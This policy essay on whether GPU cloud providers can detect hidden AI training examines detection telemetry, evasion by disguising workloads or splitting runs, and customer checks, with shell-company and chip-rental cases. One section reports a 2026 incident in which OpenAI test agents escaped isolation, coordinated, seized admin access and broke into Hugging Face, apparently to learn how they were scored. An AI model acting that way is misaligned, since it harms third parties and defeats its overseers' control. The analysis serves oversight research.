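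Banks do have a legal duty to identify their customers, which makes the follow-up experiment more worrying. The researchers set up 12 real shell companies, including some in countries with a reputation for corruption, and emailed internationally connected banks around the world to ask for accounts (*Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions*, ICIJ, 2021). Under the rules, banks should examine risky customers more closely. In *Banking bad?* (2024), Findley, Nielson and Sharman report that banks barely distinguished between high-risk and low-risk companies, if at all, and were equally indifferent to the size of the deposit offered. The researchers suspect that banks were following a routine rather than weighing risk against reward.

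Some of the banks that sent encouraging emails might have asked harder questions before opening an account. The experiment therefore provides its strongest evidence about the first screening, which is also the stage at which a neocloud would have to notice a front company.

The research also casts doubt on official inspections. The Financial Action Task Force grades countries on their rules, and *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) compared three of those grades with the behavior of 1,639 firms in 176 countries. Two of the grades barely predicted how firms behaved, and the third, on knowing who owns companies, explained less than 4% of the variation. A government would learn more about whether neoclouds check their customers by sending fake customers than by reading the neoclouds' policies.

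### Why bigger fines can make reports worse

Takáts's "crying wolf" model shows how raising fines on lax banks can backfire. A bank pays a fine if it fails to report a transaction that later turns out to be laundering, but faces no penalty for reporting an innocent one. The bank also knows more about the transaction than it can fit into a short report, so the government mostly learns only whether the bank reported it.

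In the model, a share α of transactions is laundering, and the bank's monitoring gives the right signal with probability δ. When the signal looks bad, the chance that the transaction really is laundering is

αδ / [αδ + (1 − α)(1 − δ)].

When the signal looks fine, the chance is

α(1 − δ) / [α(1 − δ) + (1 − α)δ].

If 100 of a bank's 10,000 transactions were laundering, and its monitoring correctly classified 90% of both laundering and legitimate transactions, it would flag 90 laundering transactions and 990 legitimate ones. About 8% of the flagged transactions would be laundering, compared with about 0.1% of the other 8,920.

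Now suppose a report costs the bank $50 to prepare, and the authorities have a 10% chance of uncovering any laundering the bank didn't report. These numbers are invented. In the full model, the government adjusts its investigations in response to the reports.

- With a fine below $6,000, the bank saves money by reporting nothing.
- Between $6,000 and about $446,000, it pays to report the 1,080 flagged transactions and no others.
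- Above $446,000, the bank is better off reporting all 10,000.

When fines are highest, the government receives a report on every illegal transaction, but it can no longer tell which of the reported transactions the bank suspected, so choosing targets from the reports is no better than choosing at random.

Takáts recommends lower fines and perhaps a fee for each report, so that false alarms cost the bank something. More surprisingly, the model implies that the best fine gets smaller as laundering becomes more harmful. Greater harm justifies more government investigation, which makes a missed report more likely to be discovered, so a smaller fine gives the bank the same incentive. Lawmakers who fear a catastrophe from AI would probably be tempted to set larger fines instead.

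Takáts found that the American record fitted the model. Fines and reports both rose after 2001, while money-laundering prosecutions fell and estimates of the amount laundered stayed about the same. But several things changed in those years, and Judge and Kashyap note that more fraud and better software could also explain some of the growth in reports.

Two studies from Italy seem to disagree about whether defensive reporting happens in practice. Gara and colleagues compared banks inspected in 2012 or 2013 with banks that weren't, before and after the inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially when the inspectors demanded corrections, and the increase included high-quality reports. *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?* (Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) covers 2009 to 2012, just after Italy had begun asking banks to use their own judgment instead of fixed criteria. It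 concludes that false alarms probably increased and missed cases probably fell. The study inferred the missed cases from a model because undetected laundering can't be counted directly.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because Gara and colleagues studied inspections that led to anything from a reprimand to a fine and didn't test very large penalties. In the example above, raising the fine from $3,000 to $100,000 would also produce more reports and better information. Problems start only when fines are well above $100,000. On this evidence, regular inspections with moderate consequences look safer than rare, enormous fines.

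For neoclouds, defensive reporting is mainly a danger when the aim is to find hidden developers. Providers with thousands of small customers could send a regulator more reports about ordinary startups than it can review. A provider with a dozen very large customers has too few to generate that many reports.

### Dropping customers instead of checking them

A bank can also avoid blame by refusing whole categories of customers, which is known as de-risking. Suppose a money-transfer shop brings a bank $1,500 a year in profit, and investigating the alerts on its account costs $2,000. The bank loses money on the shop even if every alert is false. It will probably close the account, and it may close the accounts of similar shops without reviewing them individually.

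GAO found that some of the 11 banks it studied in 2018 had limited higher-risk activities to manage their costs. The 11 weren't chosen as a representative sample, so the finding doesn't show how common this de-risking is. Compliance took up a larger share of operating expenses at the smaller banks, with about 2% at each of the three smallest and less than 1% at each of the three largest.

De-risking does little to separate guilty customers from innocent ones. Honest money-transfer shops lose their accounts along with dishonest ones, while a criminal with a respectable-looking company may never trigger the policy. Judge and Kashyap think the United States could improve a good deal before it has to trade off catching money laundering, protecting civil liberties and keeping financial services open to everyone. If neoclouds faced similar duties, the customers most at risk would probably be small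 foreign companies and new firms with unusual funding, whose business is worth little to a large provider.

### TD Bank

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to launder money and to breaking the Bank Secrecy Act. It had a compliance program, examiners and an internal audit group, but it let the program stagnate for nearly a decade while its business grew.

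The IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024) reports that senior executives enforced what they called a "flat cost paradigm", under which budgets were not to rise from year to year, even though profits and risks were rising. The bank postponed or canceled improvements to its monitoring. From January 2018 to April 2024, its software didn't check 92% of its transaction volume, worth about $18.3 trillion. Most of that was presumably salaries, bills and other ordinary payments, but the bank had no good way to know.

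Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank. The largest deposited piles of cash and gave employees gift cards worth more than $57,000, or about 12 cents for every $1,000 the network moved. Five employees helped another network by issuing dozens of ATM cards, which it used to withdraw money in Colombia. The bank also allowed more than $5 billion of activity in accounts it had already decided to close.

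Federal regulators and TD Bank's own auditors repeatedly identified the problems, and employees joked about how convenient the bank was for criminals. But the executives who controlled the budget had other priorities, and for years nothing bad enough happened to change them.

TD Bank's eventual penalties were severe, but the authorities didn't close the bank. It agreed to pay about $1.9 billion to settle the Justice Department's case. *Lessons Learned from DOJ's First Money Laundering Plea*, by the law firm White & Case, puts the total across all agencies at $3 billion. The settlement also capped the bank's assets, limited its expansion and brought in an outside monitor.

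A neocloud under pressure to grow would face a similar temptation to save money on compliance. It would also have less oversight than TD Bank, whose compliance failures lasted almost ten years despite full bank supervision.

### Looser rules since 2025

The United States has recently relaxed parts of this system. Banks have long had to rely on what customers say about their owners. A law that took effect in 2021 was meant to fix this weakness by requiring companies to report their owners to a FinCEN database. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States, so only foreign companies that register to do business there still have to report. A front company formed in Delaware therefore no longer has to tell the federal government who owns it.

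The database might have helped less than its supporters hoped. Britain has a public register of company owners, but its entries weren't checked, and Findley and colleagues found some for a "Mr XXXXXX" and for a Jesus Christ living in "Heaven". Even so, a false entry is more useful to investigators than an exemption, because they can try to disprove it.

FinCEN also eased banks' customer-checking duties in a February 2026 order. In April 2026, it proposed a larger reform of how regulators supervise banks. Once a bank had properly set up a compliance program, regulators could take certain kinds of action only over the most serious failures in running it, and only after consulting FinCEN. FinCEN argues that banks could then spend less time on paperwork and more on their riskiest customers. The Federal Reserve didn't join the other bank regulators in a parallel proposal, according to Mondaq's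 *Modernizing AML/CFT*. FinCEN's rule would take effect 12 months after its final version, so it can't bind banks before 2027.

This could reduce defensive reporting, since banks would have less reason to fear punishment for small mistakes. But regulators might also find it harder to act on a decline like TD Bank's before it became a disaster. They had years of warnings about TD Bank and used them badly, so it's hard to say how much the change would weaken oversight.

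### Tracing money and stopping it

The system works best when investigators already have a name. Under section 314(a) of the Patriot Act, they can ask financial institutions, through FinCEN, whether a suspected money launderer or terrorist has an account. In the 2025 fiscal year, FinCEN passed on 1,065 requests about 6,883 subjects, and the institutions found 64,259 matches.

A companion rule, 314(b), lets institutions share suspicions with each other, as Egan and Heim wanted compute providers to be allowed to do. More than 7,200 institutions have registered, but only about 65,000 suspicious activity reports, 1.4% of the total, mentioned such sharing in 2025. Legal permission alone doesn't seem to produce much cooperation between competitors.

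Good records also let governments act quickly when their priorities change. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, banks used their anti-money-laundering systems to find the assets of sanctioned Russians, drawing on information they had collected long before anyone knew it would serve this purpose. By March 2023 the United States and its allies had blocked or frozen more than $58 billion in assets.

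Neoclouds could copy this part of the system fairly cheaply. They could keep verified records of who rented which chips and for how long, and a regulator could ask all of them about a suspect at once. The regulator would first need a complete list of providers, which doesn't exist, and would also have to protect the information it collected. Reporters obtained more than 2,500 FinCEN documents in the 2020 leak, and a similar leak from a compute regulator could expose developers' plans to their competitors.

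Prevention is harder, and when it fails, stolen money is easier to recover than a stolen or secretly trained model. FinCEN's program for victims of online fraud received reports of about $363 million in stolen funds in the 2025 fiscal year. Its partners froze half of that, and victims got back $95.5 million during the year. If investigators reach a data center after a hidden developer has finished training a model and copied the weights elsewhere, they may be able to identify the developer from the neocloud's records, but switching off the machines won't retrieve the weights.

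## What can a neocloud see its customers doing?

Before the work starts, a neocloud knows how many chips a customer is renting, how they are connected and for how long. A company that rents 20,000 chips, all wired together, for several months is probably going to train a large model. Once the machines are running, the neocloud can also measure how much electricity they draw and how much data passes between them. These measurements don't include the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues interviewed six compute providers in late 2023 and early 2024 and were told that providers often collected such measurements already, to understand customers' work and improve their service.

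### From the bill to the code

The least intrusive sources are the contract and the bill, which list the customer, the type and number of chips, the network that connects them and the dates. The network matters because training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, while small groups of chips can each run a copy of a finished model independently. The neocloud has to deliver the machines, so a customer can't easily disguise the order even if it gives a false name.

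Chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours of use, indicate how much computing the customer could have done. For a small on-demand customer, they follow actual use fairly closely. Under a take-or-pay contract, the customer pays the same whether or not it uses the chips, so chip-hours give only an upper limit on use.

Power draw shows whether the chips are busy, because a working chip uses much more electricity than an idle one, although power doesn't rise in exact proportion to the calculations performed. Traffic between machines shows which of them are working on the same job. Heim and colleagues expected a large training run to have a recognizable pattern, with tens of thousands of chips working at a fairly constant rate, regular traffic within the cluster and little to or from the internet.

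The chips supply more detailed readings. Nvidia's chips report their utilization, memory use, temperature, power and data transfers, and some counters record how many instructions a chip has executed. But software has to read the counters, and on bare metal that software usually belongs to the customer.

A neocloud could answer nearly every question about what a customer is doing, including what the model is being trained on, by inspecting the customer's code and data. Providers' terms generally allow this only with the customer's permission, when it is needed to keep the cluster working properly, or when the law requires it.

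What a neocloud can use depends on what it sells. The exact limits vary with the provider and the contract, but roughly:

| Signal | Bare metal | Managed services | Confidential computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts and bills | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chip-hours | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Power draw | Yes, from meters outside the machine | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic between machines | Amount and timing, if the provider runs the network | The same, plus which job each machine is working on | Amount and timing |
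| Chip counters | Only with the customer's help or a separate management channel | Usually | Perhaps some |
| Code and data | No | Whatever the customer keeps in the provider's tools, subject to the contract | Only what the customer chooses to prove |

How much a neocloud can see depends most on which managed services the customer uses. If CoreWeave runs a customer's Slurm scheduler, it can tell when a job starts, how many machines it occupies and when it ends. The logs that customers keep in CoreWeave's Weights & Biases tools typically include the model's settings and how its errors fall during training. A regulator would learn far more from those logs than from a power meter. But customers can keep their logs elsewhere, and many probably would if CoreWeave started sharing them with the government.

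Confidential computing, by contrast, uses hardware already present in the H100 to hide a customer's code and data from the machine's owner. The owner still bills the customer and supplies the electricity, so it can still observe the first three signals.

The same hardware can also produce a signed statement about what it ran. A developer might use this to prove that it ran a required safety test, or that it didn't train on a particular dataset, without revealing anything else. In 2024, Heim and colleagues cautioned that nobody had fully validated such proofs in commercial use, and that one published method for checking training data still required the developer to share sensitive data with the checker. The developer also has to cooperate, so the technique could help OpenAI show that it is following a rule but wouldn't expose a developer that conceals what it is doing.

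### Adding up the FLOP

To apply a threshold like Egan and Heim's, the neocloud needs to estimate how much compute a customer has used. The formula is:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × active seconds

Utilization is the share of its peak speed that a chip actually achieves. Suppose a customer rents 20,000 H100s, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second, and runs them at 40% utilization. Together they perform

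20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^18 FLOP per second.

At that rate, 10^26 FLOP takes 1.25 × 10^7 seconds, or about 145 days of uninterrupted work.

The neocloud knows the number of chips exactly but may have to guess the utilization. If it assumes 40%, it will expect the customer to cross the threshold on day 145, whatever the actual utilization is.

| Actual utilization | Days to reach 10^26 FLOP | FLOP completed by day 145 |
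|---|---|---|
| 20% | 289 | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| 30% | 193 | 7.5 × 10^25 |
| 40% | 145 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 50% | 116 | 1.25 × 10^26 |

The number format can matter even more. The peak speed of 10^15 is for 16-bit numbers, and an H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers. That is why 10,000 chips were enough in the earlier example of Egan and Heim's warning system. A neocloud renting out bare metal may not know which format the customer uses. If the customer in this example ran at 50% utilization with 8-bit numbers, it would cross the threshold after 58 days. Idle time would delay the crossing. If breakdowns and pauses took up a fifth of the calendar, the original 145 days would become 181.

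Experts' estimates can also be far off. Heim and colleagues wrote that reaching 10^26 FLOP in 90 days would take around 60,000 H100s at 34% utilization. By the formula, that many chips would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP with 16-bit numbers, so about 38,000 would be enough to reach 10^26.

A neocloud can calculate an upper limit on a customer's computation by assuming that every chip runs at its full 8-bit speed all the time. At that speed, 20,000 H100s would need 29 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, so a customer who rents them for three weeks can't have reached it on those machines. This method needs only billing records and would clear nearly every customer, but it can't show that any of the others crossed the threshold.

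Even an exact total of a customer's compute doesn't show how the customer used it. A total of 10^26 FLOP could come from one training run, ten runs of 10^25 FLOP each, or five months of answering users' questions.

### Telling training from inference

Training and inference use chips differently. During inference, a model passes text forward through its layers to answer a question. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each of the model's internal numbers, and then a step that updates them. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. In a large training run, thousands of chips go through these steps in sync. They calculate and then exchange results about once a second, and their power draw rises and falls with this cycle.

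Early results were promising but came from favorable conditions. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that identified AI work with 95% accuracy on a public dataset of more than 3,000 jobs. They note that researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves on a few kinds of machine, and that a 5% error rate might be too high when an error could mean reporting an innocent customer. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed reliable classification as an open question. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* stated that nobody had yet systematically tested these methods against customers who disguise their work.

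Three studies have since done so, each measuring at a different distance from the chip. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) read nine of the chips' own counters once a second. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a current probe clamped around the cables that supply a single H200, a newer Nvidia chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a power meter for an entire data center.

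| Study | Data | Main result | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine types of chip | 98.2% accuracy | Caught 43–87% of the time |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 five-second recordings, plus 680 of disguised training | 97% accuracy | Caught 48–88% of the time, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated | Caught at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute samples, with 1% false alarms | Caught in as few as 27% of five-minute samples, but in 87% of day-long runs |

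Rahman and Tajdari ran five rounds in which one side disguised training by mixing it with other work, slowing it down or changing its rhythm, and the other retrained the classifier to catch it. In the first round, the original classifier caught some disguises only 6% of the time. After retraining, it caught every earlier disguise but was less reliable against new ones. It did worst when the evaders could study how it worked, so a neocloud would have good reason to keep its methods secret. Disguised training spread over several chips was much easier to catch, with a detection rate of at least 99.6%, though these tests used at most eight chips.

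All of this assumes the readings are genuine. Rahman and Tajdari consider a cloud customer that controls its own programs but not the underlying system that reports the counters. On bare metal, the customer may control that system too and could then send the neocloud false readings or replay old ones. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that improving the classifier would not help. Tamper-resistant counters might, but they would require new hardware protections.

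A probe outside the machine avoids the problem, and a neocloud is well placed to install one because it owns the hardware. The neocloud probably wouldn't need to monitor every chip, because a training run on 20,000 chips uses all of them in much the same way. A few dozen probes on randomly chosen machines might be enough. But Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one chip, with models much smaller than frontier models.

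A single meter for the whole building would be cheaper still, and Kimpson and colleagues found that it needs to take only two readings a second. But it detects training by its regular rhythm, so other work with a similar rhythm can trigger it. Their simulation also assigned 90% of the computing power to one main job, which is more like a data center reserved for OpenAI than one shared by hundreds of small customers.

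Disguising a training run slowed it by 28% to 69% in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests. The best disguise against Kimpson and colleagues' meter didn't slow the chips, but in small-scale training it required 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result. At those rates, a frontier developer would have to roughly double or almost quadruple the cost of an already enormous run. A hidden developer with a smaller budget and a less ambitious model might accept the extra cost, especially if it had no legal way to rent the chips.

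False alarms are a bigger problem when neoclouds screen many customers. In Rahman and Tajdari's main test, the classifier caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of everything else. If neoclouds used it once on each of 1,000 clusters doing no training and 10 training in secret, it would flag about 10 clusters correctly and 31 wrongly. Observing clusters for longer and asking customers for explanations would help, but both would take work.

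A developer such as OpenAI says publicly that it trains models, so detecting that it does so adds nothing. A classifier becomes useful when the developer has declared that a particular cluster will do only inference. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) explores a more direct check for this case. The inspector first records the electrical pattern of each permitted kind of work on the developer's own hardware, then looks for departures from those patterns. The method can fail if the developer starts legitimate work that the inspector never recorded, or if it secretly trains a model during the recording.

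### Splitting the work among providers

A developer can also defeat these checks without disguising anything, by splitting a training run across several neoclouds. If it rents 5,000 H100s from each of four neoclouds instead of 20,000 from one, it will still use 10^26 FLOP in 145 days, but each neocloud's records will show only 2.5 × 10^25. Each contract is for a medium-sized cluster, and the chip-hours stay below the threshold. Power meters and chip counters may correctly indicate training, but training on that scale is legal and common. Each neocloud can observe traffic only among its own machines, which do a quarter of the job. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says the main limitation of billing records is that each provider's records cover only the compute it supplied.

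The developer could use the four neoclouds one after another, moving the partly trained model from each to the next. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend that providers track how fast a customer is using compute as well as how much it uses in total. A customer with 20,000 chips stands out from the first week, even if it plans to leave after a month.

A developer that trains on several neoclouds at once can use a smaller cluster at each, but the clusters must exchange updates. Regular bursts of outgoing data might reveal this, and providers already measure outgoing data. But developers can now shrink those bursts by compressing the updates heavily. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) found in a simulation that large models could be trained across many small sites with ordinary internet connections, at extra cost.

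Some researchers are more optimistic about detection. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a method that relies on what cloud companies can realistically observe. Rahman and Tajdari point out that this depends on whether each provider can recognize training on its own machines. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that a combination of methods would make a secret training operation very unlikely to succeed. But MIRI, a research institute that advocates an international halt to frontier AI development, assumes an agreement that lets inspectors enter suspected sites, and neoclouds have no such inspectors to call on.

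Somebody would have to combine the four neoclouds' records and notice that they all had the same customer. The records would also have to be accurate. Auditors might check this by examining the capacity that providers supply, a method that *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates as new and moderately effective. Even accurate records would show four unrelated customers if the developer had used four shell companies.

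### What compute records leave out

A regulator who knew from complete records that a developer had trained a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP would still have to find out whether the model could help someone break into a bank or design a pathogen. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that outsiders can verify compute without seeing the model's design or training data, whereas judging a model's abilities may require access to sensitive details. This makes compute records easier for developers to accept, but it also limits what a regulator can learn from them about the model's dangers.

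Total training compute remains a reasonable way to choose which models to examine, even though it misses improvements made after training. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of these improvements. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text while working out its answers. Google's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with programming tools, found a previously unknown software flaw.

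Some of these gains require a lot of inference, which a neocloud can roughly measure. The amount of inference indicates how many copies of a model might be running, and how fast. If a developer had agreed to withhold a new model, but one of its clusters was doing much more inference than its public products seemed to need, a regulator would have reason to ask why. But Ansari found that the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act and in the revoked American executive order on AI apply only to training, so heavy inference would not have triggered either of them.

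The neocloud also couldn't tell what the inference was for. On bare metal, a cluster answering customers' questions would look much like one writing the developer's own software or testing a model's hacking skills, although the dangers are very different.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could hack, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scoring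 them.

The developer had a much closer view than any neocloud would have, and it still reacted too late. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes three important alerts:

- On June 27, a security tool noticed agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced this to a hacking test and decided that they didn't need to stop it.
- On July 5, after a shared service had failed, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They shut it down and fixed the weaknesses they had found. Testing resumed on July 7, and the agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13.
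- On July 19, another alert led OpenAI to investigate again. The next day it found evidence linking its agents to the break-in, which Hugging Face had already made public.

We can only infer what a compute provider could have noticed. If the test had run on a neocloud's bare-metal machines, the contract and chip-hours would have looked normal, because OpenAI had ordered the test and was paying for it. Power meters and chip counters would have correctly indicated that the chips were running inference. The neocloud might have recorded connections to Hugging Face, but AI developers download models and data from there all the time. Those connections would have looked suspicious only to someone who knew that these agents weren't supposed to reach the internet.

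A company providing more than bare metal would have had a better chance of noticing the agents' activity. On July 19, agents used OpenAI's public cloud account to create load balancers, which direct internet traffic to a group of machines. The cloud company presumably had a record of this, since its own systems created the load balancers. But customers create load balancers every day, and the record probably wouldn't have shown that OpenAI hadn't approved these.

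Modal, another compute provider, may have had the best opportunity to notice the attack. Agents broke into an application that a Modal customer was running on its platform and used it to relay traffic for the attack. Modal confirmed that the platform itself wasn't compromised. A sudden change in that customer's outgoing traffic might have stood out more than the same traffic from OpenAI. Even if Modal had noticed the change, it would probably have seen only a hacked customer, with nothing to connect the hack to an OpenAI test.

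OpenAI reports that one of its standard safeguards would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked afterward. The safeguard uses a second model to review an agent's actions before they run, so it needs access to the agent's commands, which a bare-metal neocloud doesn't have.

Records helped once the investigation was under way. OpenAI found stolen credentials in an outside account that its agents had used for storage, and Hugging Face had come across the same account in its own inquiry. This helped the two companies realize they were probably investigating the same attack. A neocloud's traffic logs could help investigators in a similar way, provided someone had already noticed the attack.

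## Can a neocloud tell who its customer really is?

Chip-hours and traffic logs help an investigator only if the neocloud knows which customer they belong to. It knows the name on the contract, but that name may belong to a subsidiary, a reseller or a shell company. Identifying the developer behind it takes several checks, and until recently few compute providers were legally required to do them.

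### What a full check involves

A full check would cover the details that Egan and Heim wanted from large customers, as well as the customer's ultimate parent company, the source of its money and anyone it passes the machines on to.

| Question | Evidence | How a customer could defeat the check |
|---|---|---|
| Does the customer legally exist? | Company registry, directors' identity documents | Register a real company that does nothing |
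| Who owns or controls it? | Ownership registers, the customer's own declaration | Use a nominee, who holds shares on someone else's behalf |
| Where is its ultimate parent based? | Group accounts, stock exchange filings | Rent through a company that looks independent |
| Who is paying? | The account that sends the money, audited accounts | Send the money through another company |
| What is the compute for? | A written description, compared with the size of the order | Describe a different but plausible project |
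| Who will use the machines? | The reseller's own customer records | Choose a reseller that doesn't ask |
| Has anything changed? | New checks when use grows or the owners change | Pass the first check with a small order, then expand it |

Asking who owns a customer can give a different answer from asking who its parent is. Under the 25% test for beneficial owners, a large listed company may have none, because no single shareholder holds that much. The test also misses someone who owns 40% of a holding company that owns 60% of the customer, because that person's indirect share is only 24% (0.4 × 0.6), even though the holding company controls the customer. Asking for the ultimate parent avoids this problem. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule on renting advanced chips to companies from China and other listed countries, which is based on where the customer or its ultimate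 parent has its headquarters, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

A customer's purpose is harder to verify than its identity. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, expected cloud companies to depend on customers for details such as how they test their models. A provider can still judge whether a customer's stated purpose is plausible, and should require an explanation if, for example, a small accounting-software firm asks for 20,000 linked chips.

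Resellers cause the most difficulty. Even if a reseller has to pass on its customers' names, the neocloud still relies on checks made by a company that earns money from every customer it accepts.

### Contracts and payment cards

In spring 2026, American cloud companies still had no binding duty to verify their customers, according to *Closing the Remote Access Loop* in Issues in Science and Technology. The article assumes that they collect some information anyway, especially about their largest customers, but calls this "informal awareness". Without a legal duty, a provider's main reason to investigate a customer is to make sure it will get paid.

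That reason is strong for a negotiated cluster. The neocloud needs to know that the customer can pay for several years, and if it borrows against the contract, as CoreWeave does, its lenders need to know too. A new company with no trading history would normally have to show its parent's accounts or get the parent to guarantee the payments, and either would reveal who the parent is. The two sides' lawyers and engineers will also have spent a lot of time together before signing. So a neocloud can learn a lot about who a large customer is without setting out to verify it. But a credit check covers whoever is paying, who may not be the one using the chips, and the neocloud has less need for a check if the customer pays in advance.

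Someone who rents eight chips by the hour on a marketplace doesn't go through any of this. The marketplace needs little more than an email address and a working card to get paid. The bank that issued the card has presumably identified the cardholder, but the cardholder could be an employee, a contractor or the victim of a theft. If a third party owns the machine, that owner may know even less than the marketplace.

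This gap matters more for a customer who needs only a few chips and isn't allowed to buy them than for a developer training a frontier model. To get 5,000 chips in batches of eight, the developer would need 625 separate rentals and would have to connect them over the ordinary internet.

Nvidia gives some neoclouds another reason to look into who owns their customers. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company's cloud partners face a 51% non-Chinese quota. A partner can't show that it meets the quota unless it knows which customers are Chinese.

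### A university on Amazon's cloud

Chinese public bodies publish many of their purchases online. In 2024, Reuters journalists Baptista, Potkin and Freifeld read more than 50 of these tender documents and found at least 11 Chinese entities that had sought restricted American technology or cloud services. Their article *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud and its rivals* reports that one of the entities, Shenzhen University, spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an Amazon account with access to Nvidia A100 and H100 chips, which American rules barred from export to China.

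The university bought the service through an intermediary, Yunda Technology. This was lawful because the export controls didn't yet cover remote use. Amazon could have discovered the university's role by making Yunda name its customers, but it would have had no reason to do so under a scheme that starts at a compute threshold such as 10^26 FLOP. If an H100 cost $4 an hour, $28,000 would buy 7,000 chip-hours, or about 10^22 FLOP at 40% utilization, which is a ten-thousandth of that threshold.

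The journalists also found a much larger order, from an institute of the University of Science and Technology of China that wanted to rent 500 servers with eight A100s each, or 4,000 chips. A computing center in Hefei won the contract in April 2024, but the documents didn't name the cloud company that would supply the servers, and Reuters couldn't identify it. The United States put the university on its Entity List the following month. If the supplier dealt only with the computing center, it may not have known who would use the servers.

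### Renting through Southeast Asia

In a simpler arrangement, INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health care, used about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips run by a company in Jakarta, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation. The servers came from Aivres, an American manufacturer whose parent is one-third owned by Inspur, a Chinese company that the United States blacklisted in 2023. PC Gamer reports that Aivres sold 32 racks of servers for about $100 million to Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company that had already secured INF Tech as a customer. PC Gamer says the chips reached China, but Tom's Hardware places them in Jakarta, which fits a rental better.

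Tom's Hardware treats the arrangement as legal, and INF Tech wasn't on the Entity List. Indosat seems to have known who would use the machines before it bought them, so a check would have revealed nothing new. But Indosat had no duty to tell the American government who they were for.

The British neocloud Nscale probably also knew who its customer was. Dina (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports in *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, rented 2,304 Nvidia B200 chips from Nscale in Norway. The contract was with Spring (SG), a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore. Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, puts Spring's share of Nscale's 2025 revenue at 73%. Yet Nscale's filing for a US stock market listing didn't mention ByteDance, and a supporting document described Spring only as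 a significant customer.

Nscale probably knew who was behind nearly three-quarters of its revenue. The rules at the time allowed the rental, so Nscale had no need to hide it from regulators, but an official who read only the main filing wouldn't have learned that a leading Chinese AI developer was using the chips. A requirement to report each customer's ultimate parent would have revealed this. By December 2026, Nscale had agreements worth about $3 billion with ByteDance, Tencent and other Chinese companies, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026).

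The largest case involves Megaspeed, a neocloud based in Singapore. Reuters reviewed the company's records of 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). The records include US$13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware. Some of the largest transactions were with Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. One entry is a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems, and another is a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips.

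Both amounts come to about $3.45 million per system, close to the $3.1 million Indosat paid for each of its 72-chip racks. If Megaspeed's systems were similar racks, the 440 would contain about 32,000 chips, enough for a large training run. The matching prices also suggest that Apex's deposit may have covered most of the cost of the machines it planned to use. If so, checking the source of payment would have shown that the customer was financing its own supplier.

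Apex wasn't hard to trace. *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* (Liang, 2026) reported that Apex's registered address is in a building that Alibaba and its shopping subsidiary Lazada lease. But the deposit and the order were both amendments to an existing agreement, so a neocloud that checked customers only when they first signed would have accepted billions of dollars of new business from Apex without checking again. Even a thorough check of Apex might have traced it only to Alibaba, which has cloud customers of its own, and the records don't name the final users.

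American rules still allowed companies to rent chips to Chinese customers for use outside China. Megaspeed was suspected of helping to divert hardware, but the records don't show any chips reaching China. The United States put Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies on the Entity List in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the official notice cites a significant risk of diversion but doesn't state that any took place. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, and Alibaba disputes the listing of Apex.

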